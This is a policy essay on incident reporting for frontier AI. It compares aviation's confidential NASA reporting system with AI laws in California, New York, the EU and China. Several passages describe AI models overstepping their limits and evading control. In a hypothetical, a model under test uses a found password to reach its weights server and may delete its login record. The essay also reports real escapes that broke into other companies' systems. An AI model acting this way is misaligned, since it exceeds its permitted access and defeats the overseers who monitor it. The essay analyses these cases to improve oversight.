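Both scholars could be right, because they are mostly describing different risks. Regulators can respond to real problems only if they can see them and the early harm is small enough to repair. Emotional dependence on chatbots meets both conditions, because it affects individuals and grows over months, and families notice it. P2P lending met neither. An AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon might give no visible warning before the first attack.

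Chinese regulators' priorities matter as well as their speed. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at a major AI conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin heard that the authorities remain focused on information security and politically sensitive content, and that leading Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as compliance with rules. Dangerous misuse received much less attention, and the companies had mostly not prioritized the risk of losing control of an AI system. Some of Graylin's contacts said American limits on chip exports left too little computing power for safety tests. This is plausible, but companies that want more chips have an incentive to say it.

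This may be changing, since Triolo saw a growing network of Chinese institutions that evaluate AI safety. China's pilot of AI ethics reviews, announced in May 2026, could also help because one of its aims is better reporting of the reviews (Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026)). But the examples of risk in the announcement were algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence. Zhang Linghan presents Chinese regulators' focus on observable risks instead of hypothetical ones as a strength, but the worst risks of frontier AI remain hypothetical until they happen. Angela Huyue Zhang therefore has the stronger case on frontier AI.

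### Applications and the models beneath them

The five schemes deal mainly with products that companies build on AI models, such as a virtual singer or an acne prescriber, and none is a trial of a frontier model itself. Yizhuang reviews what the language model behind a digital performer produces, but only to decide whether the performer can go on stage. Chengdu's rules mention the security of models but do not set up trials of them. The clause in China's AI Plus opinion is about applications, and Zhang Linghan observes that the 2023 rules on generative AI focus on services and leave room for technical development of models.

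The EU's AI Act explicitly separates AI systems from the models beneath them. Its sandbox provision, Article 57, covers "AI systems", while a separate chapter, enforced by the European Commission, regulates general-purpose models. A frontier developer could enter a national sandbox with a tutoring app built on its model, but that would probably not protect it from a Commission fine over the model. In November 2025 the Commission proposed its own sandbox for some systems whose developer also built the underlying model. This would come closer to a trial of the model, because the regulator would be dealing with a company that could change it, but the sandbox would still test the application.

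There are practical reasons for this. An application has a purpose, so a regulator can test whether it achieves that purpose safely, such as whether Nolla's AI picks a suitable cream. A general-purpose model has no short list of permitted outputs, and no physician could review everything it does. A regulator also couldn't end a trial of an open-weight model once its weights are public.

When sandboxes leave out the model, regulators can miss a dangerous fault because many applications may share the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on one model, and each handles 10,000 conversations during a year in a sandbox. The model has a dangerous fault that appears once in every million conversations. Each company has only a 1% chance of seeing it and will reasonably conclude that its product is safe. Together the companies handle 10 million conversations, so the fault should appear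 about ten times. Ten companies might each report an odd, isolated event to a different city, or fix it quietly to keep a clean record. A regulator could connect the cases if every sandbox required companies to report such events to a shared database and name the model and version they were using.

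## Protection for aircrew who report their own errors

American aviation has had a shared database of this kind since 1976. Aircrew, air traffic controllers and mechanics use the Aviation Safety Reporting System to describe dangerous events, including their own mistakes. In return, the government waives some of the penalties for those mistakes.

### The near miss before Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines Flight 514, a Boeing 727, was approaching Dulles airport, outside Washington, in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe. The plane hit a mountain 25 nautical miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Trans World Airlines, Inc. Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975).

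Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline told its own crews about the incident, but no system existed for telling crews at other airlines. TWA's crews could have learned what they needed to know from that incident, in which nobody was hurt.

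The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, began collecting safety reports in April 1975. Most aviation organisations opposed the programme. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a legal history of the programme, traces their distrust partly to an earlier study of near collisions, whose contributors believed the FAA had manipulated or left out the data. The FAA also fined aircrew and suspended their licences. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and private flyers, the main union of airline aircrew would support a reporting system only if the FAA did not receive the reports.

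The FAA therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation as well as space, to run the system. NASA had no power to punish anyone. It began work in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold.

Eisenbraun treats this rise as support for offering immunity. But the FAA's own programme had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so the rise was probably due more to NASA's involvement and to the aviation organisations, which now urged their members to take part. Better evidence for immunity comes from the FAA's 1968–1971 scheme for reporting near collisions. The FAA withdrew immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the scheme.

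### What happens to a report

A first officer who misreads an instrument and flies 400 feet too low for two minutes can report the error on NASA's form. The form takes about half an hour to fill in and has a separate strip for the sender's name and contact details.

NASA first checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, NASA sends it, with the reporter's name attached, to the FAA and to either the Justice Department or the National Transportation Safety Board. The first officer's report describes neither, so it goes to an analyst, who may telephone with questions. In 1979, analysts wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those.

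NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the first officer without keeping a copy. The analyst removes anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA has promised not to ask for their identities, and it says in its circular on the scheme that nobody has ever breached confidentiality under NASA's management.

If the report reveals a fixable hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever has the authority to fix it. NASA cannot order a repair itself. In one early case, a controller at Las Vegas cleared a small plane to descend to 3,500 feet at night. The captain asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. NASA had already received a similar report. It told the FAA, which changed the procedures at Las Vegas.

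NASA also publishes selected reports in a public database and a monthly newsletter, so other airlines can learn about a dangerous approach without knowing who nearly crashed there.

### What the FAA promises

*Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the FAA's current terms, which contain two separate promises. The first is that the FAA will not use a report, or information derived from it, for enforcement unless the report concerns a crime or an accident.

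The second covers violations that the FAA discovers in some other way, such as from radar or a controller. The FAA can still investigate and formally find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the person's licence if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
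- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

Even without a penalty, the finding removes the person's protection for the next five years. The report itself does not count against anyone, so an airline captain who reports three mistakes that the FAA never discovers keeps full protection for the fourth. In Jingdezhen, by contrast, a shop owner could use up the waiver for a first offence by confessing to it.

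A crew member can file a report without knowing whether the waiver will apply. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the FAA will discover an error and suspend the person for 60days. The expected penalty is a three-day suspension, and filing a report, which takes half an hour, may remove it. If the FAA later decides that the error was not inadvertent, the crew member is no worse off for having reported it. Chinese officials are in a much weaker position, because the party bodies that hear about a mistake also decide whether to forgive it.

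Until 1979, one person's report protected everyone involved in an event, and a past violation did not remove protection. That year, the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish the waiver. After a congressional hearing and protests from the aviation industry, the FAA instead limited it to the person who files and added the rule about earlier violations.

### Two captains

Richard Boeta qualified for the waiver, but only after going to court. In September 2011 he flew a small jet from Texas to Florida through airspace where planes may pass 1,000 feet above one another instead of the usual 2,000. Operators need permission to fly there. The company that held the permission for Boeta's jet had given it up four months earlier without telling him. FAA inspectors were waiting when the plane landed.

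Boeta reported the flight to NASA within 10 days, but the FAA suspended his licence for 60 days anyway. On appeal, the National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the violation was not inadvertent, because Boeta had chosen not to check the permission before taking off. In *Richard L. Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2016), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision and cancelled the suspension. The court found no rule that required a captain to check the permission before each flight, while the company had a duty to keep its aircrew informed. It also worried that people would stop reporting if they did not receive the promised protection. One judge dissented because Boeta knew that a different company had sent the flight papers, which the judge thought was a good reason to check.

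Lowell Ferguson did not qualify for this protection. In July 1979 he was the captain of a Western Airlines flight to Sheridan, Wyoming, that landed at the wrong airport, in the town of Buffalo. He had more than 12,000 hours of experience and no previous violations, and did not realise the mistake until the nose wheel sank into the ground beyond the runway.

The Ninth Circuit's *Ferguson v. National Transp. Safety Bd* (1982) upheld Ferguson's 60-day suspension. He had not used the radio aids to identify the airport, and did not ask why the runway lacked the approach lights that Sheridan had. When Sheridan told the crew about another plane on final approach, they could not see it and did not follow up. The court considered this reckless, and held that reckless conduct could not be inadvertent.

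The Fifth Circuit later quoted an illustration from the Ferguson judgment, in which someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who puts the cup on the very edge of a table has not, even if they didn't want it to fall, because they chose where to put it. The test is stricter than the Chinese Communist Party's three distinctions, which do not measure how careful an official was. But it is hard to apply in borderline cases, since the safety board and the dissenting judge thought Boeta had not acted inadvertently.

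### What the reports found

In its first three months, NASA's system received 1,464 reports and sent 130 alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early summary of its work. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts. Alerts in 1979 led one major airport to resurface a runway that was dangerously slippery in the rain, and others to correct charts and improve runway markings.

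By April 2026 NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. At the start, it issued one for every 11. The rate may have fallen because more reports now repeat known hazards, or because analysts have less time for each one. NASA's processing contract costs about $3 million a year, or roughly $24 per report.

NASA also credits the reports with contributing to larger changes, including a 1981 rule that bans unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical parts of a flight. Many people worked on that rule, and NASA has an interest in praising its own system, though it admits that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

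In 1979, however, Bond told Congress that the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports, that its regional directors had unanimously found nothing significant in them, and that much of the information was almost a year old. His complaint about the delay was fair, but his other claims are harder to accept, since the FAA changed its procedures at Las Vegas after NASA's alert and Bond was arguing at the time for abolishing the waiver.

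The strongest argument for the system is that it collects information people would otherwise keep to themselves. About 70% of the early reports included information about human error. A NASA official told Congress that people often reported mistakes they would not tell anyone else about.

### Why more reports may not mean more errors

NASA received about 5,500 reports a year in the late 1970s. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) put the figure at 32,000, and by 2017 it was 94,302. In a 2025 filing, *Supporting Statement*, NASA expected about 126,000 a year. This roughly 23-fold increase in reports does not reflect an equal increase in the danger of American flying.

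Much of the increase comes from changes in how people report. Airlines now forward reports from their own safety schemes, and these make up 107,100 of the expected 126,000 reports. Since 1979 each crew member has had to file separately to be protected, so one event can produce several reports. Controllers sent 44.5% of the reports in an early sample but 3% of those in February 2026. This smaller share may not mean that controllers have become more careful, since many now have their own reporting programme and the airlines' forwarded reports have greatly increased the total.

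As with the scooter company's brake failures, the number of reports does not always rise or fall with the number of errors. If aircrew make 1,000 altitude errors one year and report 20% of them, then make 800 the next year and report 30%, reports rise from 200 to 240 while errors fall by a fifth.

The same uncertainty affects real figures. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*, the New York Times found that near misses in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade, but could not tell whether flying had become less safe or people were reporting more. In 2025, the number of reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation's own programme fell. The foundation suggested several causes, including better safety and the time of year, but warned that employees might be reporting less. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought this could be the likelier explanation because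 NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

Voluntary reports therefore help identify what can go wrong, but they are a poor measure of how often it does. Two reports were enough to expose the danger at Las Vegas, but not to determine how many other planes controllers had sent too low. Radar tracks or flight recorders would give a better count.

### Whether protection made aircrew careless

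Bond objected mainly that immunity had weakened the deterrent against breaking safety rules. The FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline aircrew in 1976 and 1977, and Bond counted another 116 that immunity had blocked, about a quarter of the combined total. John Burton, who chaired the congressional subcommittee, replied that more than a quarter of the damage to enforcement was the FAA's fault, because it had failed to ask NASA about events within the 45 days allowed.

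Neither figure measures how carefully crews flew. A blocked case shows that somebody escaped punishment, but not that they would have flown more carefully if they had expected to be punished. Bond also complained that an airline had given its crews blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. The airline probably wanted to protect its staff from the FAA, but its instructions would also have produced the near-miss reports that the system was meant to collect.

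Supporters of the waiver argued that the few abuses had involved no accidents, injuries or deaths. This is weak evidence too, because the waiver never covered accidents, and serious accidents were rare anyway.

The 1979 compromise is a better test of whether people need such generous protection to report their errors. The number of reports had grown roughly sixfold by 1997, although Eisenbraun had feared that the narrower terms would discourage some people from reporting. More flying explains some of this growth, and the reports may have become less frank. Still, the FAA apparently did not have to protect repeat offenders or everyone involved to keep receiving reports.

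Researchers could use the five-year rule to study carefulness directly. Aircrew lose the waiver after the FAA finds a violation and regain it five years later. If protection makes people careless, flight recorders should show more altitude errors soon after the waiver returns. The comparison would have to account for experience and changes in routes, but it would be far more informative than counting enforcement cases.

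The effect is probably small, because the waiver does not cover recklessness or accidents, and a captain who descends too early risks dying in a crash.

### Confidential reports in China

China also has a confidential system, the Sino Confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from the 2000s. The Civil Aviation University of China, which runs it, answers to the aviation regulator that punishes aircrew, so it is less independent of that regulator than NASA is of the FAA.

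Years after the system opened, Boeing's chief adviser in China told Yasuda that aircrew kept quiet about problems because they feared losing their jobs. This suggests that a confidential channel had not removed the fear, perhaps because airlines could still discover and punish mistakes themselves. But one adviser's opinion cannot establish how many people used the system.

Flying in China became safe under strict punishment, which is also hard to reconcile with the view that safety depends on forgiveness. Airlines cannot hide a crash the way China's mine owners hid deaths, so they could improve their record only by having fewer crashes.

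### How far the analogy reaches AI developers

An AI version of NASA's system would be easy to set up and cheap to run, and some of its features would transfer well. A body without enforcement powers could collect engineers' reports, remove their names and warn every developer about a fault in, for example, a widely used tool for isolating models. Developers use many of the same methods, so one company's near miss may well be relevant to its rivals, just as one airline's near miss was relevant to the others that flew into Dulles.

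Anonymity would be much harder to provide in AI than in aviation. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi crews in February 2026 alone, so a report of a misread instrument could have come from any of thousands of people. Only a handful of companies build frontier models. If a report described a model that escaped during a particular kind of test, rivals could probably guess which company had built it, and its managers might know that only four engineers had been in the room. The body could remove more detail or wait a year before publishing, but either change would make the warning less useful.

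Aircrew value the waiver because the FAA can suspend their personal licences. AI engineers have no such licence and are more likely to fear their employer, so a promise from the regulator would do little for them unless it came with legal protection against dismissal.

The company, too, would have little reason to report a failure in exchange for the waiver if, unlike Cruise, it could expect nobody else to discover it. FAA inspectors met Boeta on the tarmac, and Ferguson had parked an airliner at the wrong airport, but the only evidence of an AI developer's failure may be in its own logs. The regulator would need to inspect those logs regularly before the waiver could give anyone a reason to report.

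Many failures at AI developers would also fail the coffee cup test, because they result from deliberate choices. An engineer who mistypes a setting and accidentally connects a model to the internet would pass. But suppose a company releases a model with two of its ten safety tests unfinished, and the model then fails in a way that one of those two tests would have revealed. Nobody wanted the failure, but the managers chose to release the model before testing was finished. A waiver that covered this decision would be far more generous than the one for aircrew, and would give companies a reason to skip tests.

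That generosity would also be riskier than in aviation, because the managers, unlike aircrew, don't share the physical danger their errors create. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the patients suffer before the managers do.

A voluntary system could still be valuable for small technical mistakes and near misses, especially those that several engineers know about and that reflect badly on nobody in particular. AOPA found that about 42% of reports to NASA did not involve broken rules, which means many people will report a hazard even when they have nothing to be forgiven for. A government would probably have to make companies report their most serious failures, because a company has the most to lose by reporting these and may be the only one that knows about them.

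## Laws that make frontier AI developers report incidents

Several governments already make AI companies report some of their failures. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act also requires reporting for the most capable models. China has no equivalent for AI, but since November 2025 it has required companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, whatever caused them. These laws mostly apply after a failure has hurt somebody or damaged something, so they leave out most near misses.

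### Who must report, and what

California's law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is usually called SB 53. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and four kinds of event count:

- Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or their alteration or theft, leads to death or injury.
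- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as evading its developer's control. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed some of the bill's categories to incidents that actually cause harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

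New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that New York and Illinois, whose laws both start in 2027, define an incident in essentially the same way as California. New York will therefore get reports sooner than California, but not many more of them.

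The EU's AI Act covers more models than California's law, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer of such a model must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers incidents that led directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment.

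The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives companies that sign it 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other harms. Cybersecurity breaches include cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company.

China's cybersecurity incident reporting measures apply to anyone who runs a network or provides services through one. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, defines an incident as harm to networks, information systems or their data that has negative effects on the state, society or the economy. Companies must report incidents in the top three of four grades, which include leaks of more than a million people's personal data. The reporting deadlines range from one to four hours, according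 to Stratfor's *China* (2025). The underlying duties come from older laws on cybersecurity and data, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025).

| | California | New York (from 2027) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must report** | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Largely the same developers | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Anyone operating a network in China |
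| **What counts** | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe; also some deception by a model | Essentially the same | Serious harm; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Serious damage to networks or data |
| **Deadline** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 4 hours for most companies, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |
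| **Who sees the report** | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it to other parts of government | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Provincial internet regulator; for critical infrastructure, its own regulator and the police |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the gravest cases |
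| **Reduction for prompt reporting** | None | None | No fixed reduction | Possible, at the authorities' discretion |

China is the only one of the four that offers leniency for reporting. Authorities may reduce or waive punishment if a company had taken reasonable precautions, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported the incident as required. Companies that hide an incident with serious consequences face heavier punishment. This is better than the Party's rules for forgiving officials, because reporting is one of the conditions. It has the same weakness, though, because a company can't know beforehand whether the authorities will be lenient.

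California's penalty is weak even for a company that hides a death. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report but faces no fine under the law for failing to report.

### A model finds a password

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model by asking it to repair some software. The model is supposed to stay on one computer, but it finds a password that an engineer left in a file and uses it to log in to the server that holds its weights. It looks through the folders for nine minutes, copies nothing and goes back to the repair. Another engineer notices the login the next morning and cancels the password.

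Any other developer would want to know about this near miss, because the model could have copied its weights to a computer outside the company, and other companies' engineers also leave passwords in files. Yet none of the four laws clearly requires the company to report it.

Under California's law, the login could be reportable only as deception, because it caused no death, injury or catastrophe, and using a password is not obviously deceptive. If the model had also deleted the record of its login, the case for reporting would be much stronger, but the developer could still argue that the model's behaviour did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and if it decides against reporting, the state may never learn about the login.

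New York would probably reach the same result in 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an earlier, much broader version of the act covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as unauthorised access to its weights or behaviour that no user had requested. The login might have met both descriptions. Legislators removed this wording when they brought the law closer to California's.

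The EU's definition requires harm, and reading some folders caused none. The code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits the login better, but the developer could say the breach was not serious because the server was its own and nothing was copied. In China, the same login would fall far below the grades that companies have to report.

Small changes to the event would alter some of these answers:

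| What the model does | California and New York | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks around the developer's own server | No report | Probably no report | No report |
| Also deletes the record of its login | Report only if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk | Probably no report | Probably no report |
| Copies its weights to an outside computer | Report only if it causes serious harm or involves qualifying deception | Report within 5 days under the code | Depends on the damage |
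| Breaks into another company and leaks two million people's data | Same as above | Probably report | Report within hours, though the duty may fall on the other company |

Under two of the four laws, it matters little whether the model has been released. China's measures concern damage to networks, so the model's release status is irrelevant. California's SB 53 covers internal use, and its reporting form must ask whether the incident involved internal use. A model still in training may fall outside SB 53, however, because the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If a model escaped after using only half that amount, the developer could argue that it wasn't a frontier model yet.

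The law's coverage is more doubtful in Europe. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that recent escapes had raised the question of whether the AI Act applies at all to models that break out of a testing environment.

California has one other source of information about unreleased models. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. A candid developer might mention the login in that summary. But the company writes both the assessment and the summary, so it could easily leave out a nine-minute login to a server.

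### The record by December 2026

Neither California nor the EU had published a count of reported AI incidents by early December 2026, and no fine for a missed report had become public. New York's law had not taken effect. China's measures cover every kind of network failure, so even a national total would give little information about AI incidents.

California must produce an annual summary of incident reports starting 1 January 2027. The state has to combine the reports and remove names, which will be difficult with so few frontier developers. If it received no reports, the public would not know whether nothing serious had happened, the definition of an incident was too narrow, or someone had failed to report one.

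The one public decision about SB 53's threshold suggests that the definition is a large part of the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should not have vetoed an earlier, broader bill. Fischer and Presta concluded in late November that no escape had yet clearly met the threshold.

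A month after the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Having already disclosed an embarrassing failure, OpenAI has an interest in making its rivals disclose theirs, but that is no reason to reject the request. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, also accused OpenAI of violating another part of the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments the company had committed to, including for loss of control (Forlini (2026), *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This was the group's reading of the law, not a finding by the state.

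The EU has been more active. The AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI had told the office about the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The office considered both companies' documents insufficient and asked for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews's reporting.

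Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had a duty to report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it did, but that similar incidents in future might escape the rule. Fischer and Presta think the break-in arguably fell outside the definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Given this disagreement over a break-in at another company, a developer could easily justify not reporting a login on its own server.

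The requests may also discourage developers from disclosing incidents. The two companies that volunteered information had to answer more questions, while a company that kept a similar escape secret would have received none. The office was right to ask, since a short voluntary account may leave out the cause. But it could encourage disclosure by publicly counting a prompt report in a company's favour.

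In the United States, Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report escapes. The White House's new AI task force said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

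A federal reporting process could replace California's. SB 53 lets the state designate a federal standard that is at least roughly equivalent to its own. Developers may then follow the federal standard instead, even if it doesn't require them to report anything to California. One national system would be simpler for companies, but California could lose the reports its law was meant to provide.

### When silence is cheaper

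SB 53 fines large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own published safety frameworks. It does not fine developers for having an incident, but an incident report may be the best evidence that a large developer broke its framework.

Suppose the developer had promised in its framework to keep passwords away from models under test, and the law had required it to report the login. If the developer reports the login, the state fines it $1 million for breaking the framework. If the developer doesn't report it and the state finds out, the fine is $2 million, with $1 million for the breach and $1 million for the missing report. Not reporting costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. For a login recorded only in the company's own files, that chance is probably far lower.

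If the state cut the first fine by 80% for a prompt report, as China's competition authorities did for the cartel leader Sine, reporting would cost $200,000. Staying silent would be cheaper only if the chance of discovery was below 10%. Regular inspections of the files could raise that chance above 10%.

These fines are small for a large developer, which is likely to worry more about lawsuits, lost customers and orders to stop work. A discount on the fine doesn't reduce the risk of lawsuits or lost customers. The state can influence the worry about stop-work orders by promising that a company that reports its own problem will not have to stop work for longer as a result.

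### Proposals for protected reports

Researchers have proposed broader reporting duties, combined with more protection for companies that report. The fullest list of proposals is in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Kara observes that the public learned about recent escapes from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that models broke into and the developers themselves. Because reporting laws already existed in several places, this suggests they have important gaps.

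The brief recommends that governments require reports of near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. That would cover the login, but it would also bring in many trivial reports unless the rule were precise. If a developer runs a million tests a day, and in one of every 100,000 the model tries a password it shouldn't have, the developer would file 3,650 reports a year. A regulator could ask for a prompt report only when a model gets in, and for a quarterly total of failed attempts.

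GovAI also wants governments to specify which data developers must keep, because the records that explain an incident may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices it. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* attributes this point to the European Commission. If a developer deletes login records after 30 days and discovers the login on day 45, it can't report much about what the model did, even if it reports honestly.

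Another recommendation is to develop more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to the company responsible for it. This would help victims know whom to call. It would also make it riskier for developers to conceal incidents, because a company that finds an unfamiliar AI agent in its systems could identify the developer and tell the regulator.

Kara proposes using pilots to test safe harbours meant to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how much protection AI developers need. For a year, the regulator could reduce the penalty for one type of near miss and inspect a random sample of records from developers inside and outside the scheme. Without those inspections, it could not tell whether reports rose because developers were more candid or because there were more failures, as with the brake failures in the scooter trial.

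The idea of a safe harbour for AI reports is older than the current laws. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 paper from IAPS, suggested protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. A company that deposited $50 million and recovered $10 million a year, for example, would have a continuing reason to report. The regulator would still need a way to detect bad faith, or it would return the money to companies that hid their failures well.

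*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studies nine safety-critical industries to see which features of their incident reporting might suit AI. It counts near misses as incidents and considers both mandatory reporting above a threshold and voluntary reporting. It also compares systems run by regulators with those run by agencies without regulatory powers, such as NASA. A government could use both, with serious incidents reported to the regulator and small near misses to the other agency.

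*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, is more cautious. It treats the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, and says California will need to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. That is reasonable for a law in its first year, but the state can gather little evidence about escapes if its definition excludes nearly all of them, so it should widen the definition early.

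### Confidentiality and the public

Confidential reporting could leave the public knowing less than it does now. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That concern supports keeping a working attack secret for a few weeks, but it is a poor reason to hide how a company failed once everyone has fixed the fault.

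Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also agreed to share information privately with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found the details of how they use the agreement unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues for several channels that get usable information to the right people in time. Quick warnings between developers are valuable, and companies may be more candid if their warnings aren't public. But people outside the group cannot check whether its members warned each other or fixed anything.

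A regulator can protect a report without keeping its lessons secret permanently. It could require the developer to fix the fault, warn other developers at once, and publish an account after 90 days that leaves out the details an attacker would need. Some readers would guess which company was involved, but that is acceptable for serious incidents because people whose data or safety was at risk have a good claim to know. For minor near misses, the regulator could combine several cases before publishing.

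### Immunity and negligence

The other main objection is that immunity could protect negligent companies. A developer might leave passwords in files for months, report the first escape within an hour and expect to avoid punishment. The usual reply is that immunity should exclude reckless and deliberate conduct, and should protect only the report. The regulator could not use the report as evidence, but it could still punish the company if it proved negligence with other evidence.

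That limit works less well for AI developers than for aircrew, because a report may be the only reason the regulator knows where to look in a developer's records. If the protection covers only the words of the report, it will protect almost nothing, since the regulator can soon read the same facts in the records. But extending it to whatever the regulator finds by following up the report will excuse nearly everything.

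A fixed discount avoids this difficulty. The regulator could use all the evidence but charge, say, a fifth of the normal fine if the company reported within three days, kept its records and corrected the fault. It would give no discount for reckless conduct or for a second failure with the same cause. Anyone the incident harmed could still sue. This approach fits the Commission's position, described by act legal, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, since the company can report the facts and still dispute its legal responsibility.

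### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator about incidents their company hides, so protecting them also makes discovery more likely, and any discount depends on that. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

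The law also helps employees in court. If an employee shows that speaking up probably contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. This matters because a manager can nearly always find another reason for a dismissal.

But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible. In the login example, a member of the safety team would probably be covered, but an engineer who noticed it while training the model might not be. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

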